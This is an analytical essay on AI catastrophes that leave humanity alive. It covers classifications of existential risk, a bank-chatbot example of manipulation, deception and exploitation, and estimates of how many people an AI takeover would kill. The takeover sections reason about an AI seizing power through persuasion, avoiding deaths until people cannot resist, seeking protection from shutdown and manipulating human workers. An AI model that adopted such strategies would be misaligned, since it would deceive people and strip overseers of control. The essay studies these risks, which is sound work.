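# AI catastrophes that leave humanity alive, and the case for and against manipulation of human minds as one of them

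## What counts as a catastrophe without extinction

A non-extinction catastrophe is a very large, lasting harm that humanity survives. Candidates in work on artificial intelligence (AI) include a seizure of power by AI systems that leaves survivors, a dictatorship that AI surveillance protects from revolt, a slow transfer of decisions from people to machines, and mass manipulation of human beliefs and feelings. Much of the public debate concerns extinction alone. Philosophers who study the worst possible futures use a wider notion, existential catastrophe, which means the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, whether or not humans die out. A world dictatorship that could never fall would be both a non-extinction catastrophe and an existential one. A twenty-year global depression would be only the first, because people could still recover from it.

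In one possible future, a fault spreads through the AI systems that run payments, deliveries and tax records across most of the world. Nobody dies, but savings vanish for a time, firms close, and a billion people are much poorer for several years. Engineers rebuild the systems, legislatures pass new rules, and within a decade life is about as good as it was. In another future, nobody dies or loses any wages, but AI systems gradually take over the drafting of laws, the direction of research and the command of armies. Eventually people can no longer take back control of any of these, and although elections still happen, they change nothing important.

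The first future is plainly worse for anyone alive in the early years. The argument for ranking the second as worse overall is that the depression does huge harm but ends, while every later generation lives with the loss of control. People in the first future can also act on what they learn from what went wrong, which people in the second cannot do.

This argument has a gap, because if the AI systems govern well forever, the people of the second future may live better than anyone does today. They would still have lost control, along with any better futures they might have chosen. How bad that loss is depends on whether self-government matters in its own right. Someone who values it only as a means can still rank the second future lower, because nobody could correct the government if it turned out badly after two hundred years.

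### Bostrom's and Ord's classifications

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "existential risk" and set out four classes of it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He defines them in relation to technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
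- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there. Civilisation might collapse for good, level off, or keep collapsing and rebuilding.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a form that wastes nearly all of its promise and that nobody can repair.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events ruin them permanently.

Only the first class requires that everyone die.

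Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses a simpler scheme. *The Precipice* (Ord 2020) defines existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and sorts the outcomes into three kinds by what they lock in. Extinction locks in a world without humans, unrecoverable collapse a world without civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia a world whose civilisation is intact but has "little or no value". In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord illustrated the two kinds that spare the species with survivors of a ruined environment who must live as foragers for ever, and a "world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime. Ord explicitly excludes new dark ages, however terrible, if humanity could eventually recover from them.

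The two schemes mostly agree on cases but emphasise different things. For Bostrom, a peaceful, prosperous world that permanently stops developing at roughly today's level is a clear case of stagnation, since it never reaches maturity. Under Ord's scheme, the classification depends on how much value the world has lost compared with what it could have had, which in turn depends on one's ethics. An EA Forum reference entry on dystopia illustrates this with classical utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total happiness. On that view, a permanent world in which everyone lives as well as the most privileged people of today could count as a dystopia, because a world built for happiness might contain enormously more of it. Many readers will take this conclusion as a reason to doubt classical utilitarianism.

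Ord also divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. The EA Forum entry describes an undesired dystopia as one that nobody wants. Its example, from the writer Scott Alexander, is a society whose two rules require everyone to give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and to join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the system but complies because nobody can safely be the first to stop. In an enforced dystopia, such as George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, some people want the system and impose it on the rest. A desired dystopia is one that most of its inhabitants want. The entry's example, from Bostrom, is a dazzling society of digital minds that have no conscious experience, so there is nobody whose welfare could matter, even if the inhabitants insist that their lives are good.

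The desired kind of dystopia, which its members endorse, bears most directly on manipulation. Normally, people liking their society is decent evidence that it is tolerable. If AI systems can shape what people like, that evidence is much weaker, and a population could sincerely defend its own confinement. But the category is easy to abuse. Calling a society a dystopia when its members endorse it requires either a standard of a good life other than their endorsement or an account of what went wrong in how they formed their views.

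### Outcomes worse than extinction

Neither scheme has a separate class for futures that contain vast amounts of suffering, which the literature calls s-risks. These need separate treatment because a future in which very large populations live in torment has negative value on almost any way of counting, and so is worse than one with no people in it. Extinction removes all future human happiness and misery, while a dystopia in Ord's sense has little value left.

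The Center on Long-Term Risk is a research group that studies such outcomes. Martin's report for the group, *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, describes one that comes about through changes in human values. In this scenario, AI makes ideological radicalisation cheap and extremely effective, and cruel ideologies spread better than humane ones in the resulting information environment. Human values change permanently, and suffering continues indefinitely as a result. Martin acknowledges that the scenario is speculative. It depends on two strong premises: that persuasion can become powerful enough to overwrite most people's values, and that the new values then stay fixed.

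Another reason to distinguish these outcomes from extinction is that people disagree about how bad extinction would be. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) lists several grounds on which people deny that early human extinction would be enormously bad. Some hold that an act is bad only if it is bad for someone, which makes it unclear what is lost when future people never exist. Others give preventing suffering strong priority over creating happiness. Still others think humans harm animals so much that the world would be better without them. Greaves notes that people who hold these views are still likely to regard a technologically enabled totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe. The case for worrying about non-extinction outcomes therefore does not depend on whether extinction is the worst thing that could happen, and for some people it is stronger than the case for worrying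 about extinction.

### What it means to lose power

Several of these futures involve disempowerment, the loss of people's ability to shape what happens to them and to their society. The word covers quite different situations, and *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three of them, starting from two ordinary senses of "power".

Power over someone is the ability to get them to do what they would not otherwise do. It isn't always objectionable. A basketball coach, for example, has it over a team that has agreed to the training. When the power is illegitimate, Bales calls it domination. Power to do something is the capacity to act, and the kind Bales cares about most is the capacity to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful activity. Losing that capacity is incapacitation. The third situation, disenfranchisement, happens to humanity as a whole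 if AI systems rather than humans determine how civilisation develops.

Bales describes a future in which humans keep the Earth and run a flourishing society on it, while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy for a civilisation of their own. Nobody gives the humans orders, but humanity is still disenfranchised because it has no say over the vast majority of what happens. Bales leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment, and suspects that the question can't be settled separately from how bad such a future would be.

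Humans would not necessarily lose power if AI systems gained a great deal of it, because power to do things is different from power over people. Domination requires someone to dominate, so one side can gain this power only if another loses it. But the usual reason for expecting AI systems to gain power is that money, energy and technology help with almost any goal. These provide power to do things, which AI systems and humans can gain at the same time. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and the patients become more capable too. Anyone arguing that powerful AI would disempower humans therefore has to show either that AI systems would use their capacities to control people, or that they would take resources people need.

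An AI might dominate people without using its power over them. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account, being able to interfere with people at will is enough to dominate them, which is why a slave with a kind master is still a slave. A benevolent AI that could overrule everyone would therefore dominate humanity even if it never did so. Bales thinks this kind of domination follows fairly readily once AI systems are capable and entrenched enough, and focuses on the harder question of whether they would exercise their control. When people disagree about whether to fear AI takeover, some may mean that AI could control humanity and others that it would.

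### Four questions that place a scenario

Scenarios can be compared mainly on four questions: how many people die, who holds power, how well the survivors live, and whether anyone can undo the change. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use similar criteria of biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency. They treat recovery separately because two societies in the same present state can have very different prospects. Welfare is also a separate question, since people may live well or badly whether or not they hold power.

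| Scenario | How many die? | Who holds power? | How well do people live? | Can people undo it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Everyone | No human | Nobody is left | No | Existential |
| AI takeover with survivors | Anywhere from none to billions | AI systems | Anywhere from comfort to misery | Probably not, if the AI systems guard their position | Existential if permanent |
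| Stable totalitarianism | Perhaps few | A small ruling group | Badly, for most | Not from within | Existential if global and permanent |
| Gradual disempowerment | Perhaps none | People on paper, AI systems in practice | Perhaps well at first | Early on, yes; later, perhaps not | Existential only if it becomes permanent |
| Mass emotional dependence | Few directly | Existing governments and firms | Worse for many, in ways that are hard to see | Probably | Serious but recoverable |
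| A wave of AI fraud | Few | Existing governments and firms | Victims are poorer and trust falls | Yes | Serious but recoverable |

Whether a catastrophe can be reversed affects its classification far more than the death toll does, but it is also the hardest thing to establish. Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that in fact destroys a large fraction of the future's value, and points out that nobody could apply this definition with certainty at the time. If an AI-backed dictatorship took over the world tomorrow and fell after thirty years, the takeover would not have been an existential catastrophe, but nobody could have known that when it happened. The alternative is to define the term by expected value, weighting the value of each possible future by its probability. A regime with a 90 per cent chance of lasting for ever would then count as an existential catastrophe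 from the day it took over. This definition is more useful for decisions, but applying it requires estimates that reasonable people will dispute.

The claim that a catastrophe is permanent therefore needs its own argument. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a society's failure to recover by some date does not show that it never will. They apply the same standard to gradual disempowerment. People often delegate decisions, and delegating them to AI is not a catastrophe as long as people can still revise the rules, replace the system or take the decisions back. To call disempowerment existential is to claim that people would permanently lose these options.

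They also give a formula that shows what goes missing when risk assessments look only at disasters. Let $C$ be a civilisation-scale disaster that AI brings about, $E$ any of the permanent outcomes (extinction, collapse or disempowerment), and $Q$ the chance that humanity avoids all of them once the disaster has happened. Then

$$P(E) = P(C)(1-Q) + P(E \text{ without } C).$$

To use invented numbers, if there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster and a 95 per cent chance that humanity comes through it, disasters contribute 0.5 percentage points to the total risk. If there is also a 2 per cent chance of sliding into permanent disempowerment without any disaster, the total is 2.5 per cent, and four fifths of it comes from disempowerment without a disaster. Someone who asked only how likely a disaster was and whether people would survive it would miss that larger share.

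The two recoverable rows are judgements about each harm on its own. Mass emotional dependence would mean that a large share of people rely on companion chatbots, which firms offer as friends, partners or confidants, so heavily that it damages the rest of their lives. Martin sketches a version in which addiction to virtual company leads to neglect, disorder in children's development and finally social breakdown. Martin puts this in a broad group of slow structural failures, and rates the group as highly plausible but moderate to low in severity, because no obvious path leads from it to existential catastrophe. Those ratings come from first intuitions, so they are weak evidence, but the underlying reason seems sound because governments, firms and families would still exist and could change course.

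Fraud is a still clearer case of a recoverable harm. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives the example of WannaCry, a cyberattack that cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, a serious loss that the service survived. But Bales's larger point is that harms that are survivable one at a time may interact and do much more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. For instance, fraud and disinformation might wear down the trust that a government needs in order to respond to an attack on its power grid. Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to investigate. It implies that a harm society could recover from while everything else is working may not be recoverable when several things break together.

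### Six kinds of influence

Bales links disempowerment to manipulation, since shaping what other people believe and want is one way to exercise power. AI systems could steer civilisation this way while humans kept every formal office. Bales does not class this as disenfranchisement but thinks it raises similar issues. Whether such shaping is harmful depends on how it works, since teachers and scientists change beliefs too.

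An example helps to distinguish the forms of influence. Dana, a self-employed plumber, needs £8,000 for a van and asks a bank's chatbot for advice. The bank offers a five-year loan at 14 per cent, which would cost about £186 a month and £3,170 in total interest. A local credit union offers a three-year loan at 9 per cent, which would cost about £254 a month and £1,160 in total interest.

In rational persuasion, the chatbot gives Dana honest reasons that she can examine. It shows her all four figures for the two loans and recommends the credit union unless she cannot afford £254 a month. Dana can see why she changed her mind and can endorse the change. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by AI, describes rational persuasion as influence through transparent argument.

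Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. Suppose the chatbot has picked up from Dana's messages that she is ashamed of an earlier bankruptcy. It tells her that people who hesitate at this stage usually end up letting their families down again. That has no bearing on which loan is cheaper. If this works, it is because shame makes her want the conversation to end. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. It argues that manipulation is at its core hidden influence that subverts someone's power to decide, and that the harm is to the person's autonomy. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, by the same three philosophers, defines online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits weak points in a person's decision-making.

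Deception is influence through false beliefs. Jones and Bergen, following Susser and colleagues, treat it as one type of manipulation. For example, the chatbot falsely tells Dana that the credit union has stopped lending to the self-employed. She may reason perfectly well from what she has heard, and the fault is in the information the chatbot gave her.

Coercion limits Dana's options without distorting her beliefs. The chatbot tells her, accurately, that the bank will cancel her overdraft tonight unless she signs. She fully understands her situation but has no acceptable alternative to signing.

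The idea of a nudge comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes what people pick, without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. Here the application form opens with the five-year loan already ticked, and Dana can untick it with one tap. Whether a nudge is also manipulation depends on the case. It is hard to call a default covert if Dana notices it and can easily reject it, but one that works only if she overlooks it, as the bank expects, comes close to the hidden influence that Susser and colleagues describe.

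Exploitation means gaining unfairly from another person's weakness or need. Suppose the credit union turns Dana down, and the bank knows from its data that no one else will lend to her this month. The chatbot offers her a loan at 40 per cent interest and explains the terms fully and honestly. Dana accepts, and given her position she may be right to. The chatbot has not tricked or threatened her, so a test that checks only for deception or hidden influence would not flag this conversation. A firm can also combine exploitation with manipulation, by first cultivating a need and then charging to meet it.

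### Where philosophers dispute the line

The account of manipulation as hidden influence doesn't fit some ordinary cases. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle lists tactics that Irving might use to get his friend Tonya to do what he wants. He might nag her continually, make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his (gaslighting), or let her know that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if she refuses (emotional blackmail). Noggle thinks each could reasonably be called manipulation. But nagging is hardly secret, and emotional blackmail works only if Tonya knows about the threat. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation can be a form of pressure too mild to count as coercion.

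The view that manipulation bypasses reason also has counterexamples. Suppose an unbelieving politician fills a speech with scripture so that religious voters will think they share a faith. The voters reason competently when they infer from these apparent beliefs how the politician will probably vote, so the politician has used their reasoning rather than bypassing it. The working definition of manipulation above covers this case only if "weakening" someone's reasoning includes giving them misleading evidence.

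Noggle himself treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. As *Interpersonal Manipulation* summarises his view, a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion. The politician's speech fits this account well, and so does the chatbot's line about Dana's family, which is meant to make her feel more shame than the facts warrant. *Interpersonal Manipulation* grants that the account handles many standard cases and avoids the counterexamples to its rivals, but ultimately rejects it.

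The definition is hard to apply to AI because it refers to what the manipulator thinks, and it is disputed whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, have beliefs or intentions in the relevant sense. Jones and Bergen describe two ways to avoid the problem. One is to drop intention and count any output that misleads people. This is simple, but it treats a random error the same as a falsehood that appears only when it benefits the system. The other is to define intention by behaviour, and test whether a system that can give the accurate answer departs from it when the incentives or instructions change. Jones and Bergen call this strategic deception, and researchers can test for it without deciding what goes on in a machine's mind. The philosopher Michael Klenk suggests defining manipulation instead as careless influence, in which the influencer picks a method because it works, without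 caring whether it helps the other person to see reasons. An indifferent system could easily meet that description.

Selecting true facts in order to mislead is the hardest case, and probably the most common one in commerce. The chatbot correctly tells Dana that the bank's loan would save her £68 a month, but leaves out that she would pay about £2,000 more in interest. If she comes away believing that the bank's loan is cheaper overall, then on Jones and Bergen's definition the chatbot has deceived her without stating anything false. If she never thinks about the total, the case is less clear. The omission can count as manipulation on the hidden-influence account because Dana does not know about it. It can also count on the trickery account if the aim was to make her give the monthly figure more weight than it deserves.

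But even an honest adviser leaves out most of the facts, and might start with the monthly cost because Dana has said that cash is tight. Jones and Bergen accept that there may be no clear line here between rational persuasion and manipulation. A reasonable test, close to what Susser and colleagues say about autonomy, is whether Dana would still accept the advice if she learned how the chatbot had chosen what to tell her. She would probably forgive a summary chosen to suit her budget and resent one chosen to raise the bank's profit margin, even if the two were identical. The test is hard to apply from a transcript alone, because the transcript does not record why the chatbot chose those facts.

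## Would humans survive an AI takeover, and would an AI have a use for them?

Manipulation can be a lasting catastrophe only if people survive it. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize effectively all power against the wishes of the people who built them. Human extinction would then be a serious possibility but far from certain, although many discussions of takeover assume it. There is much less reason to expect AI systems to keep people as livestock for their energy, labour or feelings, as they do in some science fiction, because most of what makes people worth exploiting today depends on institutions that an all-powerful AI would no longer need.

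### The argument for extinction

The best-known case for extinction comes from Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) considers a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, that is indifferent to people and has some other goal that more energy and matter would help it reach. Living things on Earth contain a lot of energy, and the Sun contains vastly more. If the AI encloses the Sun to collect its output, the Earth freezes and everyone dies, even though the AI never set out to kill anyone. Having plenty of asteroids to mine doesn't protect the Earth, because the AI can take both, and it has reason to take the Earth as long as that yields more energy than it uses to collect it.

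Soares also gives a reason unrelated to resources. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might compete with the first. Soares thinks an AI would find it easier to get rid of people than to watch all of them closely enough to stop this.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues against the hope that an AI would leave us alone because we use so little. The Earth catches about 0.000000045 per cent of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to any particular stranger just because it is a small part of his wealth. He might if he wanted to, and Yudkowsky's point is that whether an AI spared us would likewise depend almost entirely on whether it wanted to.

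Industrial growth could also kill people without any takeover or hostile plan. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a world where robots do almost all the work and buy almost all the goods. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food on it, people cannot outbid machines for the remaining food, and most of them starve within a few years.

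### How much concern would be enough?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied under Soares's post that the resource argument only works if the AI is completely indifferent to humans. Keeping the planet habitable might delay the AI's expansion into space by about a month. That delay would be tiny compared with the billions of years the AI could spend using its share of the reachable universe. Christiano guesses that killing everyone would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources.

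Humanity as a whole would happily pay $100 a year, about a trillionth of the world's annual output, to treat fictional characters well, even though people hardly care about them. If AI systems have motives as messy as ours, a faint preference for human survival could easily outweigh the gain from killing everyone, but a faint preference against it could also tip the decision the other way. Christiano puts the chance that a takeover kills billions of people at around 50 per cent, and sees no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify 99 per cent.

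Most of Christiano's 50 per cent comes from other causes. A weak AI may need to kill people to carry out threats or to make sure they can't stop it. AI systems at war with each other may grab whatever puts them a few days ahead, because a lead that small can decide who owns the universe, even though a few days' delay would hardly affect its long-run output. An AI may also have a goal that people couldn't survive, such as turning the Earth into a data centre.

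Soares replied that the post was only about a truly indifferent AI, and conceded that an AI might well care a little about something resembling humans. But Soares expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity, and does not count that as survival. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, develops this argument. People who care about nature might still remove parasites that eat animals alive. Similarly, an AI that cared about people might alter them, grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world, or hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever.

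These examples show that "caring a little" covers many things, most of them bad for us. They are weaker evidence that everyone dies, since in several of them people live on in a damaged or confined form. One weakness of Christiano's reply is that it relies on humans, the only example we have of minds this capable. Nobody knows whether training on human writing and human feedback makes a machine more or less likely to care about weaker creatures than evolution made us.

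A slight fondness for people would not outweigh a real threat, so the argument about rival superintelligences needs a separate answer. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a secure AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human, and that the guards would use a modest amount of energy compared with a human body. That seems right for an AI that already controls everything, but it does not show that humans would be safe during the struggle beforehand, when the AI might lose.

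### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all living people on average, with a 25 per cent chance of literal extinction. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and very speculative. They are still useful because they give the inputs to these estimates, so a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and see how the estimates change.

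Industrial expansion is the largest item. Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive isn't enough. It might fail because the AI is impatient and a month's delay matters to it, because several AIs are racing each other, or because the AI never gets round to acting on so minor a goal. That gives

$$0.85 \times (1 - 0.20) = 0.68.$$

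There is also perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the AI cares enough to spend more than a thousandth of its resources. Greenblatt cuts the 20 per cent failure rate to 15 per cent to allow for this, which raises the chance that industrial expansion does not kill a large share of humanity to about 72 per cent. Some AIs may not want rapid growth at all, which raises it a little further. That leaves about a 25 per cent chance that the expansion does kill a large share, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. On average, the expansion then kills about 30 per cent of people, with 15 points from extinction, 7 from other futures where most people die, and 7 from those where fewer do.

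Greenblatt thinks an active motive to kill people is unlikely but possible. People are prominent in the data that AI systems learn from, so an AI could end up with some strange goal about them. Greenblatt estimates an 8 per cent chance of many deaths from this cause and a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

The takeover itself could kill most people or almost nobody, depending on how strong the AI is. A weaker AI has more reason to use something like a pandemic, and failed takeover attempts by other AIs could also kill many people. Greenblatt guesses that, if industrial expansion does not kill everyone, the takeover would kill 25 per cent of people on average and have a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone.

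| Cause | Chance that everyone dies | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% |
| A motive to kill or alter people | 4% | No figure; 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% |

Adding the three extinction figures gives 24 per cent, and treating them as independent gives 22 per cent, so 25 per cent is rounded up slightly. In the other 75 per cent of futures, Greenblatt expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds 26 points and brings the average death toll to roughly half of humanity. The 35 per cent is consistent with the other inputs: among futures with survivors, industry kills about 16 per cent of people on average, the takeover about 21 per cent, and active motives a few per cent, which combine to about 36 per cent.

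So half of humanity dying is an average over very different futures. It isn't a prediction that about four billion people will be left.

### What the estimate depends on

The 85 per cent chance of a small motive is the input to worry about most. In the discussion under the LessWrong copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt later split it in two. There was a 35 per cent chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. And there was a 75 per cent chance that trade would give it a reason to, provided that the AI was open to such trade and nobody offered more for some other outcome. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is

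$$1 - (0.65 \times 0.25) \approx 0.84,$$

which is close to the original figure.

An AI might keep humans alive in order to trade with powers other than humanity. An alien civilisation that it meets later might reward it for having kept us alive. A still more speculative version is acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each do something for the other because each predicts that the other will reciprocate. Greenblatt thinks these two kinds of trade make up about 60 per cent of the case for an AI having a small motive to keep us alive.

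Without trade, the chance of a motive falls to 35 per cent and the chance that people survive industrial expansion to about 30 per cent. Someone who thinks bargains with aliens are too speculative to count on should therefore expect far more deaths than Greenblatt does. During the discussion, Greenblatt also raised the estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from 25 to 35 per cent.

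One commenter questioned whether an AI that cared only slightly about humans would leave them anything at all. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI deciding what to do with each star might never choose to leave one to the humans. Greenblatt replied that another kind of caring means setting aside a tiny share for something however rich you become. Most people would not wipe out an alien species to gain one more galaxy, even though a galaxy is an enormous sacrifice. Both descriptions fit some human behaviour, and it is unclear which would fit an AI.

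An AI that likes having humans around might also be satisfied with something that merely resembles them and is easier to provide, as a child who wants a pet may be satisfied with a plush toy. This is Soares's worry about imitations again, and it would apply even to an AI that set aside a generous share of its resources.

### Rewired survivors count as dead

Greenblatt's definition of death includes some people who are still biologically alive. It covers any change made without informed consent that the person would consider as bad as death, or that turns them into an extremely different person. Greenblatt's example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. Copying someone's mind into a computer also counts as death if the person would object even after reflection.

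So the 50 per cent includes some cases of the worst kind of manipulation, in which people survive but the AI has replaced their preferences. Someone else could call the same future both survival and a dystopia. Soares's refusal to count imitations of humanity as survivors has a similar effect. These figures are therefore not comparable with answers to a survey question about human extinction, where respondents probably have ordinary death in mind.

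Reclassifying deliberate rewiring would probably have little effect on Greenblatt's total. It belongs with the active motives, which get only an 8 per cent chance of mass death, so moving it elsewhere would lower expected deaths by a few points at most. Greenblatt's definition of killing also excludes milder manipulation. An AI that talked people out of their political views over ten years, or made them lonely and dependent, would not be killing them in this sense, so those people count in the half that survives.

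### Few deaths or total extinction?

Another critic of the estimate objects to its middle range and expects outcomes to cluster at very few deaths or at extinction. Plane accidents follow this pattern, since most kill nobody and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Societies' defences, such as hospitals, armies and power grids, keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths soar. People would also fight back. If an AI's factories began to boil the oceans, humanity would either defeat the AI or give it a strong reason to kill everyone, so it is hard to see why it would kill four billion people and then spare the rest.

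This critic puts a 63 per cent chance on superintelligence killing fewer than 1 per cent of people, 8 per cent on it killing between 1 and 99 per cent, and 29 per cent on extinction or a few survivors kept as if in a zoo. Given a takeover, the critic expects about 89 per cent of people to die. Adding half of the middle 8 points to the 29 for near-total death and dividing the total by 37 gives that figure, so the 63 per cent must consist of futures in which AI never seizes power. The forecast therefore gives almost no weight to a takeover that spares most people.

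The clustering argument is convincing about open war, but less so about an AI that gains power slowly through persuasion and people's reliance on it, because people won't desperately resist something they haven't noticed or have voted for. Greenblatt argues that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that killing people early can backfire by provoking a stronger response. An AI that can gain control gradually may do better to avoid killing anyone until people can no longer threaten it.

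Several commenters disliked the comparison with coups, and they have a point. A general who seizes a country usually wants to rule it, so he needs people to rule. An AI may have no interest in ruling people, so they might not be safe later even if it took power without bloodshed. We can learn something from coups about how an AI might take power, but very little about what it would do with people afterwards.

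Greenblatt and Christiano both think these disputes should hardly change how hard anyone works to prevent a takeover. Even if people lived comfortably afterward, humanity would have suffered an existential catastrophe if it had lost nearly all of its former prospects. The disputes do matter for whether manipulation belongs on the list of possible long-term outcomes. On Greenblatt's numbers, there is about a three in four chance that some people survive a takeover, so manipulation clearly belongs on the list.

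### Would an AI keep people in order to use them?

In Greenblatt's account, humans survive because something cares about them or compensates the AI for keeping them alive. In the livestock scenario, the AI keeps them because it benefits from doing so. Horses are a useful test of this second reason, because their population fell by more than 80 per cent from its peak around 1910, after cars and tractors took over most of their work. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides the remaining horses into those that stayed useful and those that somebody loved. It argues that people could not stay useful to a superintelligence, which would have better uses for the same matter and energy.

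Farming people for energy, an idea *The Matrix* made famous, would give machines little power. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 8.4 million joules, an average of 97 watts, nearly all of which leaves the body as heat. Yudkowsky rounds this to 100 watts, or 0.8 terawatts for eight billion people. Capturing all of this heat would supply only 4 per cent of the roughly 20 terawatts the world already uses.

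A perfect harvest is impossible, because body heat is only lukewarm. A heat engine running between skin at 34°C and a room at 20°C can turn at most

$$1 - \frac{293}{307} \approx 4.6\%$$

of the heat into useful work. (The two temperatures are in kelvins.) For all of humanity that comes to about 37 gigawatts, the output of a few dozen large power stations.

But all of this energy came from food, and growing, moving and cooking the food takes more. The machines would get far more energy from burning the grain, and more still from covering the field with solar panels. Panels convert around 20 per cent of sunlight into electricity, whereas crops typically store 1 per cent or less. Yudkowsky brings up the 800 gigawatts to make a different point, that an AI could keep everybody's body running with little of its energy if it wanted to. An AI would therefore gain no energy by farming us and lose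 very little by sparing us.

### Labour, while it lasts

The need for labour is a much more serious reason to keep people alive. An AI that took over before robots could mine ore, run chip factories and repair power lines would depend on the people who do these jobs, and if it killed them, its computers would eventually stop. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, disagree about how long that dependence will last. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will be able to maintain and expand itself without any human help within ten years. Lee gives this less than a 10 per cent chance of happening within twenty years, has a median estimate of fifty years, and thinks it may never happen.

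Lee and Cotra disagree mostly about the physical world. Lee points to small delivery robots that worked well on a university campus six years earlier and still aren't everywhere, even though the hardware seemed to need no breakthrough. Robots wear out, repairs cost money, and much of the knowledge that keeps a chip factory running has never been written down. Cotra thinks that robots are limited more by their software than their hardware, and that companies will train AI on the undocumented skills because automating them is profitable.

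Cotra and Lee can both imagine an intermediate stage, where an AI makes the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do what it tells them. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because someone has to be on site when, for example, a machine gets stuck at a mine in Chile. Lee also hopes that people wouldn't put up with it. The AI would have a strong reason to make sure they did, and manipulation might work better than force, since workers who believe in what they are doing need less guarding. Of all the ways an AI might exploit people, this one has the clearest economic logic, but it would end as soon as machines could do the work more cheaply.

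Some people expect human labour to keep its value even then, because of the economic principle of comparative advantage. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Freedonia makes both faster than Sylvania, yet both countries save work by trading. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia concentrates on buns and Sylvania on hotdogs, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

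The principle of comparative advantage is correct, but it does not protect anyone's life. It shows who should do which job to get the most output, and as *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains, the resulting wage may not cover what people need. It also assumes that the weaker party keeps its land. Suppose a field that feeds one worker could instead hold solar panels, powering machines that produce ten times as much as the worker. An owner of the machines who doesn't care about the worker gains more by taking the field than by trading with the worker. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends this argument to advice. The diversity of human opinions may be valuable, but a superintelligence that wanted diverse opinions could design minds that differed far more than people do and used less energy.

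### Money, attention and votes

Fraudsters, lenders and app companies can use AI to take people's money. An AI acting for itself could also want money, to rent computers or hire people who don't know who is paying them. In each case, the money is useful only if somebody accepts it. Once an AI runs the mines, factories and power plants directly, it no longer needs to buy anything from people, so their savings are worth nothing to it.

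Attention is valuable because of what it leads to. An app company sells its users' attention to advertisers because some users will buy things, and a political movement wants attention because some of its audience will vote or march. For an AI that needs people's cooperation, attention also provides a chance to influence them. An AI that no longer needs customers, voters or helpers has no use for attention in itself.

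Human votes matter more during the struggle for power than after it. Parties and companies gain from them now, and an AI could gain from laws that gave it property, legal rights or protection from being switched off. In the scenario that Critch and Tsimerman describe, AI systems begin as advisers to politicians who all but promise to approve whatever the AI recommends. Some countries later let AI systems stand for office, and robots come to outnumber people as voters, workers and consumers. By then human voters can't decide anything, so there is no reason to court or deceive them. Their protests change nothing, and when farming collapses, nobody with power needs them to be fed. The scenario is fictional, but it shows how an AI could have reason to manipulate people for years and then suddenly lose that reason.

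### Approval and emotion

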